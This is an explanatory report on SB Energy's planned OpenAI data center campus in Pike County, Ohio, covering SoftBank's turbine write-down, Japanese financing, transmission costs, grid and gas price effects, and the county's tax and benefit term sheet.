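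By early 2026, SoftBank had reserved more than 13 GW of generating capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders*. The buyer was Silver Bands 7 LLC, a subsidiary in which SoftBank and its second Vision Fund have invested. By 30 September, payments under these arrangements had reached about $9.48 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026).

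On 10 November, SoftBank reported a loss of about $3.73 billion on this equipment. About $2.85 billion was advance payments that SoftBank could not get back, and $880 million was the cost of changing and settling contracts. Yoshimitsu Goto, SoftBank's finance chief, said the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment and now had to reassess whether it had bought the right things, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). The Wall Street Journal attributed the loss to SoftBank reserving far more turbines than it could use.

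Many readers connected the loss to Ohio because SoftBank's financial report listed the campus among the projects the equipment was for. On 11 November, SoftBank updated its results presentation to say that the loss was unrelated to the Ohio data center or its power project. The write-down covered equipment no longer included in the company's revised plans, none of it for Ohio, according to Eastmoney's *软银称37亿美元减记与美国俄亥俄州数据中心项目无关* (2026), a Chinese news report on the clarification.

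Both statements can be true, because Silver Bands 7 was buying for several sites. SoftBank could drop what it had reserved for some of them and still keep enough for Ohio, since 13 GW is nearly 4 GW more than the Ohio plants are supposed to need. SoftBank's accounts do not support a complete cancellation. The lost advances come to about 30% of what it had paid. Tom's Hardware's headline says that SoftBank "kills" all 13 GW, but the article gives that figure as the amount reserved.

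Outsiders still can't fully check the clarification. SoftBank decides which turbines go to which project, and it had a strong interest in protecting the Ohio project's reputation while SB Energy was preparing to sell shares. SoftBank has not published the sizes and delivery dates of the turbines it still holds, which would show whether the Ohio plants can open on time.

Elon Musk had claimed shortly before the results that SoftBank had defaulted on turbine orders. SoftBank replied that this was "simply not correct at all". A default means failing to pay what a contract requires, whereas SoftBank described negotiated changes, settlements and a decision to give up its deposits. It may recover some of the money through rebates. EconoTimes reported that the subsidiary could receive up to $2.1 billion over ten years if it buys more equipment, but SoftBank could not put a value on the rebates and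 left them out of its accounts.

After the loss, SB Energy still told investors in its November amendment that it has "access to turbine reservations that meet our project timelines", as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. "Access" is a careful word, since a different SoftBank subsidiary made the reservations, for plants that SB Energy does not expect to own.

The reservations put SoftBank's money at risk in power equipment, even though Japan is supposed to pay for the plants. By September, SoftBank had paid $9.48 billion to reserve equipment for all its US sites, about five times the first Japanese loans for Ohio. If Japan's funding arrives as planned, the company that owns the plants will presumably take over the Ohio turbines and repay SoftBank for its deposits. If the funding is late, SoftBank will have to keep paying the manufacturers, find another buyer or give up more reservations.

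### Work for Japanese suppliers

Japan hopes to get some of its money back as orders for Japanese factories. Under the memorandum, the US side is to choose Japanese suppliers where it can. SoftBank organizes the Portsmouth Consortium, which gives those suppliers a way to take part in the project. Its members include Hitachi and Toshiba, which make equipment for power stations and grids. But GE Vernova, one of the few makers of large gas turbines, is also a member, so much of the most expensive equipment could still come from a US company.

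No orders had followed by the time JBIC announced its loan on 1 May, six weeks after the consortium's launch. JBIC wrote only that some Japanese companies had "expressed interest" in supplying generation and transmission equipment. It also lists the financing among its untied loans, which do not require the borrower to buy Japanese goods. The Japanese government justified the project mainly by arguing that AI data centers have become important to industry and national security, and that joint work on them would make both countries' supply chains more resilient.

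The consortium helps SoftBank politically as well as commercially. It lets SoftBank present a US campus that will serve an American AI company as a project for Japanese industry.

### Emissions and the environmental review

Although SB Energy began as a renewable power company, its largest project will depend on one of the world's largest groups of gas plants. If efficient plants ran at full output all year, their carbon dioxide emissions would be roughly:

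9.2 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 81 million megawatt-hours
81 million × 0.37 tonnes ≈ 30 million tonnes a year

That is about 2% of what all US power plants emit. Actual emissions would be lower if the plants ran below full output, and much higher if the developer chose simpler turbines that do not reuse their exhaust heat. The estimate also leaves out methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines.

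JBIC put the project in Category A on 18 February, the day after the US government announced it. This category is for projects likely to do significant environmental harm, and the bank normally studies a full environmental impact assessment (EIA) before lending to them. In its public listing, *Natural Gas Generation Project* (2026), JBIC promises to release the assessment "once the EIA is obtained".

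The bank then approved the funding without it. JBIC's *Interim Environmental Examination Report* (2026), dated 29 May, explains that the necessary documents were not available when the bank had to decide. The bank used a clause in its guidelines that allows it to approve funding on condition that it carries out the review later. The memorandum's deadline may explain the hurry. JBIC signed the loan 43 weekdays after the US announcement, and Japan can be required to pay as soon as 45 business days after receiving notice of a project.

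The bank had little to review at that stage. The form attached to the report describes plants on about 2,000 acres of private and federal land in and around Pike County. The developer entered "Undecided" three times for the scale of activities such as groundwater pumping, land clearing and logging. It said it had mapped out the permit process and was ready to apply when necessary.

Even so, JBIC expected no significant harm to critical habitats. This is hard to accept at face value, because the developer had not chosen the turbine sites and the bank itself had placed the project in Category A partly because it was in or near sensitive areas. The report's only statement on air and water quality, noise and waste is that "appropriate measures are expected to be taken", and it contains no estimate of the plants' carbon emissions.

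Lending before reviewing a project weakens a lender's position, because it is harder to demand changes once money and reputations are tied to the project. JBIC responds that its approval is conditional and that it will monitor the permits as the project goes on. It also plans to apply the environmental and social standards of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, which include consulting local people. The loans are staged, with more than 94% of the money still to come after April, so JBIC could hold back later loans until it had seen a proper assessment. But this would be awkward for Japan, because the United States could treat a refusal to fund the project as grounds for higher tariffs.

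## Who pays for the new power lines, and could other customers bear costs?

SB Energy has promised to pay the full $4.2 billion for new transmission lines and substations, which AEP will build and own. If it keeps that promise, other customers won't pay for this equipment. But the campus will compete with them for electricity and natural gas, and the promise does not cover any resulting price increases.

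### Three lines and a new substation

AEP plans to connect the campus through Baku, a new substation in Pike County. According to AEP Transmission's *Piketon Area Improvements Project* page, three 765-kilovolt lines would meet there, from the Gavin substation to the east, Hanging Rock to the south and Adkins to the north. With several lines, the grid can keep running if one fails.

The Gavin line is the furthest along. It would be about 50 miles long and cost about $1.1 billion including the Baku substation, according to Ohio Farm Bureau's *Jackson Pike Scioto Vinton counties, Ohio*, a guide for landowners along the routes. The other $3.1 billion or so of the $4.2 billion is presumably for the Hanging Rock and Adkins lines and for work at existing substations. The Hanging Rock line would run about 43 miles, 33 of them new and the rest rebuilt.

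No US grid uses a higher voltage than 765 kilovolts. Raising the voltage lets a line deliver the same power with less current, and less current means less energy lost as heat. Compared with a 345-kilovolt line made of the same wire, the losses fall by about 80%:

(345 ÷ 765)² ≈ 0.20

A 765-kilovolt line can also move six times as much energy as a 345-kilovolt line, according to AEP Ohio (2026). Switchgear Magazine reported of another Ohio project that one such line can supply around two million homes and takes up much less land than several smaller lines. The campus would draw as much power as about 7.5 million homes, so one line would not be enough.

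The lines still need a lot of land. AEP plans steel towers 155 to 200 feet tall on a strip about 200 feet wide. Over 50 miles, that strip covers about 1,200 acres.

### Why the first 800 megawatts can use existing lines

The campus's first 800 megawatts would use only about a sixth of the 4,860 megawatts that the enrichment plant's five 345-kilovolt lines were designed to carry.

AEP can't just give the other five-sixths to SB Energy. It has to keep some capacity free in case a line fails, and the wider grid must have power to send. In the 1950s, a group of utilities built two coal plants, Kyger Creek in Ohio and Clifty Creek in Indiana, to power the enrichment plant. Those plants now supply other customers, so spare capacity on the lines doesn't mean there is spare generation.

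In March, AEP Ohio expected power to begin flowing to the site in 2029, but in August OpenAI gave the date as 2028. AEP was most likely referring to the new lines and OpenAI to the old ones.

### What Ohio and PJM still have to decide

Each new line needs approval from the Ohio Power Siting Board. The board scheduled a public hearing on the Gavin line (case 26-0426-EL-BTX) at Jackson High School for 27 October. On 3 November, parties to the case filed a settlement, a set of proposed conditions that the board can adopt, change or reject.

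According to Cape Fear Advisors, one condition involves a study by the grid operator, PJM. How much this limits AEP depends on whether it only has to submit the study or must wait for PJM to confirm that the line is the right solution. The parties settled before PJM had determined how 10 GW of new demand would affect the surrounding grid.

The Hanging Rock line was at an earlier stage and did not yet have a case number when AEP held public meetings about it in late September. A delay to one line could limit how many buildings SB Energy can switch on, but it would not necessarily stop the campus.

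PJM plans to study the project as a whole, under the name "Flagship", according to Howland's (2026) article in the trade outlet Utility Dive, *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*. The study would cover AEP's 765-kilovolt lines, about 10 GW of data center demand and about 10.2 GW of gas plants.

Under PJM's "state agreement approach," one state asks for lines that serve its own policy and accepts responsibility for the cost. When PJM instead orders a line of this size to keep the grid reliable, it normally spreads half of the cost across customers in its whole region. New Jersey has used the state agreement approach twice to plan connections for offshore wind farms (PJM, 2024).

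This protects customers in Pennsylvania or Virginia well, but it protects Ohio customers less, because their state would be responsible for the cost and would rely on SB Energy to pay it. If SB Energy stopped paying, Ohio customers could have to cover the cost, unless the agreement put the loss on AEP or someone else.

PJM may also find that the campus requires stronger lines or substations elsewhere, called network upgrades. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees PJM, issued an order on how PJM connects very large customers. In July, consumer advocates from five states complained that the order did not address who pays for network upgrades, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*.

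SB Energy's partners describe its promise differently. AEP Ohio says SB Energy will pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission work, while OpenAI promised that SB Energy would cover "the full cost" of the upgrades and new lines that the data center needs. If the work costs $5 billion, SB Energy would clearly pay the extra $800 million under OpenAI's wording, but under AEP Ohio's, someone else might have to. The $4.2 billion estimate also predates PJM's study, so the final cost could easily be different.

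### Up front or over many years?

The companies announced the $4.2 billion without a payment schedule. AEP Ohio wrote that it and SB Energy would explain their "proposed cost-recovery approach" in later filings with regulators.

SB Energy could pay AEP as construction proceeds. AEP would then have little of its own money at risk, and other customers would have no large debt to repay if the campus later ran into problems. But SB Energy would have to raise billions of dollars before most of its buildings earned rent.

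The alternative is for AEP to pay for construction and recover the money through charges on SB Energy's electricity bills. This is easier for SB Energy and more profitable for AEP, because regulators let a utility earn a return on money it invests in its own network. But it leaves a balance that SB Energy still owes for many years. Suppose SB Energy repaid the $4.2 billion evenly over 20 years, ignoring interest, and stopped after five:

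$4.2 billion × 15 ÷ 20 = $3.15 billion

AEP would then have to recover $3.15 billion from its security, its shareholders or its other customers.

AEP's investment plans fit the second method slightly better. In March, it expected to invest $72 billion from 2026 through 2030. Howland (2026) reported in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* that the five-year plan had reached $100 billion by late October, partly because of the generation and transmission that data centers need. If the $100 billion includes the Piketon lines, AEP expects to pay for at least some of the work first.

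### What protects AEP if the campus is late or smaller?

By October, AEP was counting the campus as contracted demand. It said its contracts with large customers had risen 22%, or about 15 GW, to 84 GW, mainly because of SB Energy's 10.4 GW. This suggests that SB Energy had signed some agreement with AEP since March, when the federal government wrote that the two companies "will agree" to a special rate. But AEP has previously counted preliminary letters of agreement as well as full service contracts, so the total does not show how much SB Energy would owe if it withdrew.

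Ohio's standard rules for data centers are the best guide to what AEP might require. In July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, which regulates local utilities, approved terms for new data centers that use more than 25 megawatts in AEP Ohio's area. They must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up. They must also prove they can afford this and pay a fee if they cancel.

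Under those terms, a customer that reserved 10.4 GW would have to pay for at least 8.8 GW after the ramp-up. If SB Energy built only half the campus, it would pay for about 3.6 GW it did not use. The terms give other customers strong protection for 12 years, but transmission lines last for several decades.

SB Energy's special rate could be stricter or looser than the standard terms. The most important term is the amount of cash or bank guarantees AEP can claim, because a minimum bill is worth little if the customer is bankrupt. NVIDIA's credit support for the first half of the campus extends to power costs, which may help SB Energy keep paying.

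Ohio electricity customers have already borne costs from two coal plants built to power the enrichment plant. In 2003, the federal government stopped buying the coal plants' power, and their owners had to find other uses for it. When the coal plants later lost money, Ohio's legislature made customers across the state cover part of the losses, although those customers had never agreed to support the plants. The legislature did not end the charges until 2025.

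The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members are factories that use a lot of electricity, raised the same concern in *Who Pays for AEP's Piketon Power Line?* (2026), soon after AEP proposed the Gavin line. Its energy director, Lindsey Short, asked whether the data center customer would bear the whole cost or whether other customers would pay part of it. AEP Ohio's president, Marc Reitter, had said in March that the plan protects the utility's customers from the cost of the new lines.

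SB Energy's co-chief executive, Abhijeet Sathe, answered the manufacturers at their energy conference in August. "We'll pay for all the transmission on the project ourselves," he said, as quoted in the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PORTS Project Shows What Big Investment Should Bring* (2026). His promise does not cover what happens if SB Energy can't pay.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

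Federal officials also point to President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is meant to stop ordinary customers from paying for data centers' energy infrastructure. US technology companies have signed it, according to EnergyTech's *DOE Partners with Softbank and AEP Ohio* (2026). The US Department of Energy announced in March that the Ohio project complies with the pledge.

The pledge is not a law, and the department named no penalty for breaking it or agency to check compliance. Any protection that AEP's customers could enforce would have to come from SB Energy's contract with AEP or from orders by Ohio's utilities commission and FERC. The federal government has some informal power over the project because it leases land to SB Energy and chose the gas plants for Japanese funding. But it wants the campus to succeed, so it may be reluctant to use that power.

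The pledge also covers less than the department's claim that the campus will come "at no cost to American families". The department cited the $4.2 billion for transmission as evidence of compliance. It did not offer a similar payment for higher market prices, which could cost other customers more than the lines.

### How the campus could raise electricity prices

PJM runs two markets that affect customers' bills. In the energy market, power plants earn money for the electricity they produce each hour. In the capacity market, PJM pays them to be available when demand is highest. Each market sets a price that applies to buyers across a wide area, so a large new customer can make electricity more expensive for everyone else even if it pays for everything it uses.

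Capacity prices in most of the region have already risen from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $333.44 for the year starting in June 2027. The later price was the maximum the rules allowed, and PJM still bought about 6.6 GW less than its reliability target. Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, blames data centers for much of the increase. It has argued that large new data centers should bring their own generation, and that PJM should not connect them until it can supply them reliably.

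The department expects the project to lower local bills instead, which is possible. The campus could help pay for existing parts of the grid, leaving less for other customers to cover, although a large discount in SB Energy's special rate would shrink that contribution. If the new gas plants open on time, they could also sometimes produce more than the campus needs and push market prices down.

### If the first buildings open before the gas plants

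OpenAI expects SB Energy to switch on the first 800 megawatts in 2028. The smallest gas plant is unlikely to get state approval before 2027, and a plant of that type usually takes about three years to build. On that schedule, the first buildings would rely on PJM's existing power plants for a year or two.

At full use, those buildings would need about 7 million megawatt-hours a year. They would also need capacity. At the maximum price from the 2027 auction, that would cost roughly:

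800 MW × $333.44 × 365 days ≈ $97 million a year

The campus would pay this itself, so on SB Energy's bill nothing would appear to have shifted to anyone else. But the extra demand could also raise the price for other buyers, who need about 135,000 megawatts through the auction. If the price rose by just $10 per megawatt-day, they would pay:

135,000 MW × $10 × 365 days ≈ $490 million a year

That is about five times what the campus would pay for its own capacity, but only about $7 a year for each of the 67 million people in PJM's region. The $10 increase is an example, not a forecast. PJM buys capacity in advance, based on expected demand, so the campus could affect prices before it uses any power.

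If the price is already at its maximum, the added demand can't push it higher. Instead, customers face a higher risk of blackouts during a heat wave or cold snap, because PJM has fewer plants in reserve.

To deal with such gaps, PJM proposed a plan that would let it cut power to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. In October, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). The decision leaves room for Ohio to set its own conditions, such as requiring SB Energy to reduce its power use in emergencies until the gas plants are running.

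The following month, PJM proposed studying large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). This would help PJM spot a mismatch between the campus and its plants early, but it would not make the plants open sooner.

### "An electron for an electron"

Sathe also promised the manufacturers that the project would produce as much electricity as it uses, saying, "We’re going to generate an electron for an electron." Days later, SB Energy told investors that it did not expect to own or operate the gas plants, so keeping this promise will depend on other companies.

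The promise is easier to keep over a whole year than hour by hour. The 10.2 GW of gas plants that PJM plans to study could probably produce as much in a year as the campus uses, since computers rarely all run at full power. But AEP lists the campus's demand as 10.4 GW, slightly more than all the plants could produce even with none closed for repairs, so the campus would at times draw on the same plants as everyone else.

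Capacity is a further problem. PJM counts a plant for less than its full size because equipment breaks down and gas deliveries can fail in extreme cold. In recent auctions, it has counted efficient gas plants at about three-quarters of their size:

10.2 GW × 0.75 ≈ 7.7 GW

That is well below what PJM would require to cover a 10 GW customer. Even if every plant were built, SB Energy or its supplier would have to buy more capacity in the market, which would keep some upward pressure on the price other customers pay.

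SB Energy's promise to offer surplus generation to the grid would help only if the surplus came when other customers needed the power. Its promise to offer surplus transmission capacity may be more useful, because three large lines would give AEP new routes for power across southern Ohio. But AEP has to keep some of that capacity free in case a line fails.

### Gas prices

The plants would also compete with homes and factories for natural gas. At full output they would burn roughly 4% of what the Appalachian gas fields produce. The region has plenty of gas and producers could drill more wells, so the long-term effect on prices may be small. Prices would rise more if the plants opened faster than producers and pipeline companies could add supply.

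Higher gas prices would raise both the gas and electricity bills of many households. A home that burns 80 million BTU of gas a year would pay about $8 more if the price rose by 10 cents per million BTU. Its electricity would also cost more, because gas plants often set the price in PJM's energy market. An efficient plant burns about 6.4 million BTU to produce a megawatt-hour, so the same increase would add about 64 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour, or around $7 a year for a typical home. SB Energy's payments for transmission would not offset either increase.

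## What has Pike County been offered, and what would it give up?

If SB Energy builds all 17 data center buildings, local governments, schools and a new community foundation in Pike County would receive about $3.3 billion to $4.1 billion over roughly two decades. In return, the buildings would be exempt from property tax for 15 years, and SB Energy would pay no sales tax on construction materials. These terms come from a nonbinding term sheet that the county commissioners approved on 18 November 2026. The two sides had not signed a final agreement by late November.

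### How far the deal has got

The county began negotiating with SB Energy in July. The term sheet's final text dates from 1:30 a.m. on the day of the vote, and the presiding commissioner said the board was seeing the whole document for the first time, Salley reported. The county's lawyer said at the same meeting, "There won't be any money until we sign the definitive agreement."

Pike County describes the terms as proposals from its own officials and asks for public comment before any final agreement. It marks one term as not agreed and leaves the conditions of another open. This implies that SB Energy has informally accepted the rest, but the company has not signed anything that binds it to them.

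The commissioners held a comment session on 24 November. John Oberle of Ice Miller, the law firm representing the county, said, "Nothing has been decided" (Salley, 2026, *Do our lives not matter?*). Five days later, WKKJ's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026) still described the term sheet as a first draft, with some numbers yet to be added.

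### Payments in place of property tax

The largest part that has a firm price is $1.5 billion in payments in lieu of taxes. SB Energy would pay a fixed sum each year for every building in operation, and each building would get a 15-year, 100% exemption from property tax. With all 17 buildings, the annual payments come to:

$5,411,764.71 × 17 buildings × 15 years ≈ $1.38 billion

SB Energy would also make $120 million in early payments, bringing the total to $1.5 billion. It would owe $10 million within five business days of signing the final agreement, $40 million in September 2027, $50 million in September 2028 and $20 million in September 2029. These payments would be due even if no building is running, so the county would have some income during construction.

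The rest depends on how much SB Energy builds. With five buildings, the same terms give:

$5,411,764.71 × 5 buildings × 15 years ≈ $406 million
$406 million + $120 million = $526 million

That is about a third of the advertised amount. If SB Energy stopped after the six Bobo Road buildings in the permit records that Salley reviewed, the total would be about $607 million.

The annual payment also stays the same for 15 years. If inflation averaged 2.5%, the last payment for a building would buy about 29% less than the first.

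Seven local bodies would share the money according to current property tax rates: Pike County, two townships, two school districts, the career and technical center, and the board that funds mental health and addiction services. At full size, the campus would pay them $92 million a year, or about $3,400 per county resident, based on the population of 26,759 given in OhioSE's *SE Ohio Counties*.

### $300 million for the rest of the county

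Another $300 million would go mostly to places that get no share of those payments. SB Energy would pay the county $100 million when it secures construction financing for each of the first, third and fifth buildings.

Each $100 million would include $49 million for the county's general fund, $20 million for a new charity called the Pike 2040 Foundation, and $5 million for each of two school districts and three villages. The remaining $6 million would go to 12 townships, with $500,000 for each.

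SB Energy would owe this money only if a new Pike County port authority approved a full sales tax exemption for construction materials. An Ohio port authority is a public development body that doesn't need to have a port. It commonly arranges such an exemption by taking legal title to a building and leasing it back to the developer.

Much of the lost tax would be the state's. Ohio charges 5.75% in sales tax, and counties add a smaller local rate. If the exemption covers both, as "100%" suggests, SB Energy would save $300 million in state tax alone once it had bought about $5.2 billion of materials:

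$300 million ÷ 0.0575 ≈ $5.2 billion

A campus of 17 very large buildings could easily need that much. The county would then collect a payment for an exemption that mainly costs the rest of Ohio.

### The sales tax guarantee and Ohio's freeze

The most valuable item is SB Energy's proposed guarantee of $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion to the county over 15 years, in place of local sales tax on computing equipment. That is about $5.9 million to $8.8 million a year for each operating building. The guarantee matters because SB Energy may obtain a state exemption that would eliminate the county's sales tax on the computers. It is also among the least settled items, as its conditions "remain under consideration" while the company talks to the state.

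Ohio has offered data centers a sales tax exemption on equipment and construction materials since 2013. The state had projected that the exemption would cost $136 million in fiscal 2025, but it cost nearly $1.6 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In late May, Governor Mike DeWine told the Ohio Tax Credit Authority, which grants the exemptions, to stop considering new requests after its 1 June meeting while a legislative committee studied data centers. Exemptions the authority had already approved stay in effect, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Ohio Governor Directs Pause on New Data Center Sales, Use Tax Exemptions* (2026). The term sheet's wording, "if the Company obtains" an exemption, suggests that SB Energy does not have one.

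The legislature has not settled the matter either. In June, a dispute over the tax break blocked a last-minute attempt to pass data center rules, as Donaldson (2026) reported in *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* In August, DeWine left the decision to the next governor, who takes office in January 2027. Business groups and labor unions want the exemption back and warn that Ohio could lose investment to other states. But a nonprofit group estimates that state and local tax breaks for data centers cost Ohio's public schools $374 million a year, according to The Times Leader's *Data center sales tax incentives come under debate* (2026).

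The county could collect more without a state tax exemption. If the computers in one building cost $10 billion and the local tax rate were 1%, OpenAI would owe $100 million, and it would owe the tax again each time it replaced the computers. Under the guarantee, that building would bring in $88 million to $132 million over 15 years. The guarantee protects the county if the state grants the exemption, but the county would lose money by accepting the guarantee in place of tax that OpenAI would otherwise owe.

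DeWine's freeze covers requests to the Tax Credit Authority, so it would probably not stop a Pike County port authority from exempting construction materials.

### What the package is worth

SB Energy would also put $2 million into a Project Coordination Fund, and top it up twice by as much as $2 million, to cover costs that local bodies incur because of the campus. The county wants up to 15 years of annual payments to the Pike 2040 Foundation, but it gives no amount and notes that the idea "has not been agreed to".

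| Part of the package | 17 buildings | 5 buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Payments in lieu of property tax | $1.5 billion | $526 million |
| Payments tied to construction financing | $300 million | $300 million |
| Sales tax guarantee (conditions open) | $1.5–2.25 billion | $441–662 million |
| Project Coordination Fund (maximum) | $6 million | $6 million |
| Total | $3.3–4.1 billion | $1.3–1.5 billion |

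At the commissioners' meeting, an official called the offer the "largest community benefit package in the country". The claim depends heavily on the sales tax guarantee, which makes up about half of the total at full size. Pittsylvania County, Virginia, and the neighboring city of Danville expect $2.5 billion to $3.3 billion over 20 years from a data center project by the developer Stack, according to WSLS (2026). If all 17 buildings are built, Pike County's package would be worth more than that with the guarantee, but about $1.8 billion without it.

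The foundation could become a major institution in a small county. It would get $60 million from the financing payments and at least a fifth of any cash paid under the guarantee. At full size, that would be $360 million to $510 million over 15 years, so residents have a strong interest in who appoints its board and how it awards grants.

### What the county would give up

Pike County's financial tables list what the county would receive but don't estimate the tax it would give up, so readers can't tell from the term sheet whether $1.5 billion is a good price for the property tax exemption.

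A rough calculation shows what an estimate would have to settle. If property tax came to 1.5% of a building's market value each year, SB Energy's annual payment would equal the tax on a building worth about $360 million:

$5.41 million ÷ 0.015 ≈ $360 million

A data center building with 472 megawatts of computing capacity would cost several times that. Its taxable value would be lower than its construction cost, because Ohio does not charge most businesses property tax on equipment, and some of the cooling and electrical systems may count as equipment. But if the county valued each building at $2 billion, the tax would be $30 million a year, more than five times the payment. The real rate and values could differ a good deal from these examples.

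Pike County should have more bargaining power over a tax exemption than a typical rural county. SB Energy has leased nearly all of its planned capacity at this site to OpenAI, and it would struggle to find another site with as much spare transmission capacity and federal support. The usual argument for an exemption, that the developer would otherwise build somewhere else and leave the county with no tax, is therefore weaker here than in most places.

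Pittsylvania County, by contrast, will tax both the land and the computers. Cardinal News (2026) reported that Stack must pay at least $48.5 million a year once it has bought all the land, a minimum based on acreage. Pike County would need nine buildings in operation to get as much from its payments in lieu of property tax.

Nearby Scioto County is considering a 75% property tax exemption for a $1 billion data center. The developer's payments would start at $500,000 a year, according to Scioto County Daily News. Pike County would get more than ten times as much per building, but its buildings would probably be much larger, and it would give up all the property tax on them.

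The exemptions in the Pike County term sheet do not apply to the power plants and utility transmission lines, so AEP's new lines could become an important source of property tax. Tax revenue from the gas plants is less certain because the US Department of Commerce partly owns them, and local governments generally cannot tax federal property. The county would need to determine whether it can tax plants under partial federal ownership.

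The county's map of the project also leaves out land north of the former enrichment plant, and WKKJ inferred that this land was not yet part of the negotiations. If SB Energy builds there, the final agreement will have to specify whether the same payments apply.

### Community funds

SB Energy and OpenAI have made promises that do not depend on the county's deal. According to SB Energy, OpenAI matched its $40 million community benefits commitment in August as part of their commercial agreement, bringing the fund to $80 million. OpenAI may therefore have a contractual duty to SB Energy to pay its half, but residents would not necessarily have a right to enforce it.

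OpenAI values the companies' benefits for Pike County and Ohio at more than $160 million. Over half of this, $84 million, is credits for OpenAI's own software tool, Codex, for about 844,000 students across the state. Few of those students live in Pike County, and the credits will cost OpenAI less than their list price if students leave them unused.

In August, OpenAI also forecast "hundreds of millions of dollars" in state and local tax revenue over the project's lifetime and said property taxes would mainly support schools. Under the November term sheet, schools would instead receive a share of SB Energy's payments during each building's first 15 years.

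### Job promises

The companies forecast 35,000 construction jobs through 2032 and 2,500 permanent jobs. Federal projections are lower, at up to 30,000 construction jobs at the peak and more than 1,000 permanent ones, according to J News Network's *Leaders talk jobs, investment as PORTS campus takes shape in Pike County* (2026). The construction figures may be compatible, because the companies could be counting everyone who works on the site over six years. Both construction figures exceed the county's population, so many workers would have to come from elsewhere and find housing.

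The 2,500 permanent jobs in the term sheet are only the company's estimate for the full campus. Their average salary would be about $110,000, roughly twice the income of a typical Pike County household. If jobs were proportional to the number of buildings, five buildings would provide about 735. Stack accepted a stricter arrangement in Virginia, where it must pay if it misses its job targets.

The project also has a memorandum of understanding with North America's Building Trades Unions. OpenAI vaguely describes its purpose as a commitment "to the project being built". Such memorandums usually record shared intentions, and OpenAI did not specify wages, the number of union jobs or the share of local workers. OpenAI says that it and SB Energy "will work to prioritize" local workers and contractors, but this does not set a hiring quota.

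### Support and opposition

Supporters see the campus as a rare chance to replace the work the region lost when the enrichment plant closed. Pike County Commissioner Tony Montgomery wants young people to be able to stay, get good jobs and buy homes. US Senator Bernie Moreno said the site was finally getting a development "after 40 years of promises". State Senator Shane Wilkin argued that the campus would benefit workers, schools and infrastructure while the companies covered their own costs.

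The Athens County Independent's *Appalachian Ohio a target for data centers* cites Georgia Institute of Technology research finding that data centers mostly help metropolitan areas and bring "negligible gains" to rural counties. Data centers need few permanent workers, and their owners buy most of the expensive equipment elsewhere. Pike County could be an exception because the project is so large. If the forecasts are right, the permanent staff would earn about $275 million a year, equal to more than a quarter of the county's current economic output of about $1 billion. Many of the workers would probably commute from neighboring counties, so some of that pay would leave Pike County.

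About 100 people filled the room for the comment session on 24 November. Residents talked about contaminated land, relatives who had died of cancer, letters from land buyers, water, noise and the future of their homes. Many of these concerns began with the enrichment plant. Vina Colley, who recorded the meeting, has campaigned over the plant's contamination for more than 40 years. Money for schools and villages may not compensate people living beside the site for another large industrial project.

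Residents also had little time to study the deal before the commissioners approved it. The board responds that the vote did not commit the county to anything and that it was sharing the document as soon as it was ready. Oberle said the county had sent more than 28,000 postcards to homes and that there had been 25 open houses. The county has fewer people than that, so the postcard total probably includes repeat mailings or homes outside the county. Oberle also acknowledged that construction would cause "some disruption".

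The companies have answered the most common objections by promising to limit water use and pay for grid upgrades. OpenAI's yearly report is meant to cover water use, energy, local hiring and community investment. The company also plans an "Ohio Community Compact" with residents and local officials that would turn its principles into specific public measures. Until these commitments are in a signed agreement with penalties, residents will have to rely mainly on public pressure if the companies don't keep them.

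## Who will use the computers, and on what terms?

OpenAI has leased all of the campus's planned computing capacity, 8,024 megawatts, for 20 years. Both sides have signed the leases, so this part of the project is firmer than the funding for the gas plants or the deal with Pike County. But OpenAI owes no rent until SB Energy has capacity ready, and it can end leases if SB Energy misses certain deadlines.

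### How OpenAI became the tenant

OpenAI was an obvious candidate for tenant even before the government announced the campus. When OpenAI and SoftBank invested in SB Energy in January 2026, the companies also formed a preferred partnership to build data centers. OpenAI would contribute its own data center design, and SB Energy its experience with construction and energy. Morrison Foerster, SoftBank's law firm on the deal, describes the partnership as non-exclusive, so SB Energy could still look for other tenants and OpenAI for other developers.

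SB Energy presented the Ohio campus in March without a customer, much as it had planned its Texas buildings before OpenAI agreed to lease them. By early summer, news outlets were reporting that SB Energy and OpenAI were in talks about Ohio, and the companies announced the deal on 17 August.

OpenAI signed 17 leases, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* (2026), though most coverage describes only one. SB Energy plans 17 buildings, so each almost certainly has its own lease. Each lease could then start when its building is ready, and one could end without the others, unless the contracts link them. Both OpenAI and SB Energy's lawyers give the term as 20 years, but Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* gave it as 10.

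The tenant named in the leases may be an affiliate of OpenAI rather than OpenAI itself. In a share-sale filing excerpted by Renaissance Capital, SB Energy describes OpenAI and SoftBank as customers "through their affiliates". If the affiliate that signed the leases has few assets, SB Energy would need a financially stronger company to guarantee the rent.

### Is any capacity left for others?

OpenAI has leased all of the campus's computing capacity, 8 GW-IT. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI*, a notice from SB Energy's law firm, NVIDIA is financially supporting the initial 4.25 GW-IT and has an option to support the other 3.75. The campus's remaining 2 GW or so is for cooling and losses.

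This leaves little room for the federal research on fusion, quantum computing and national security that the Department of Energy said in March the campus "could" support. In its August statement, OpenAI named the department as a project partner but did not mention federal research among its plans for the computers.

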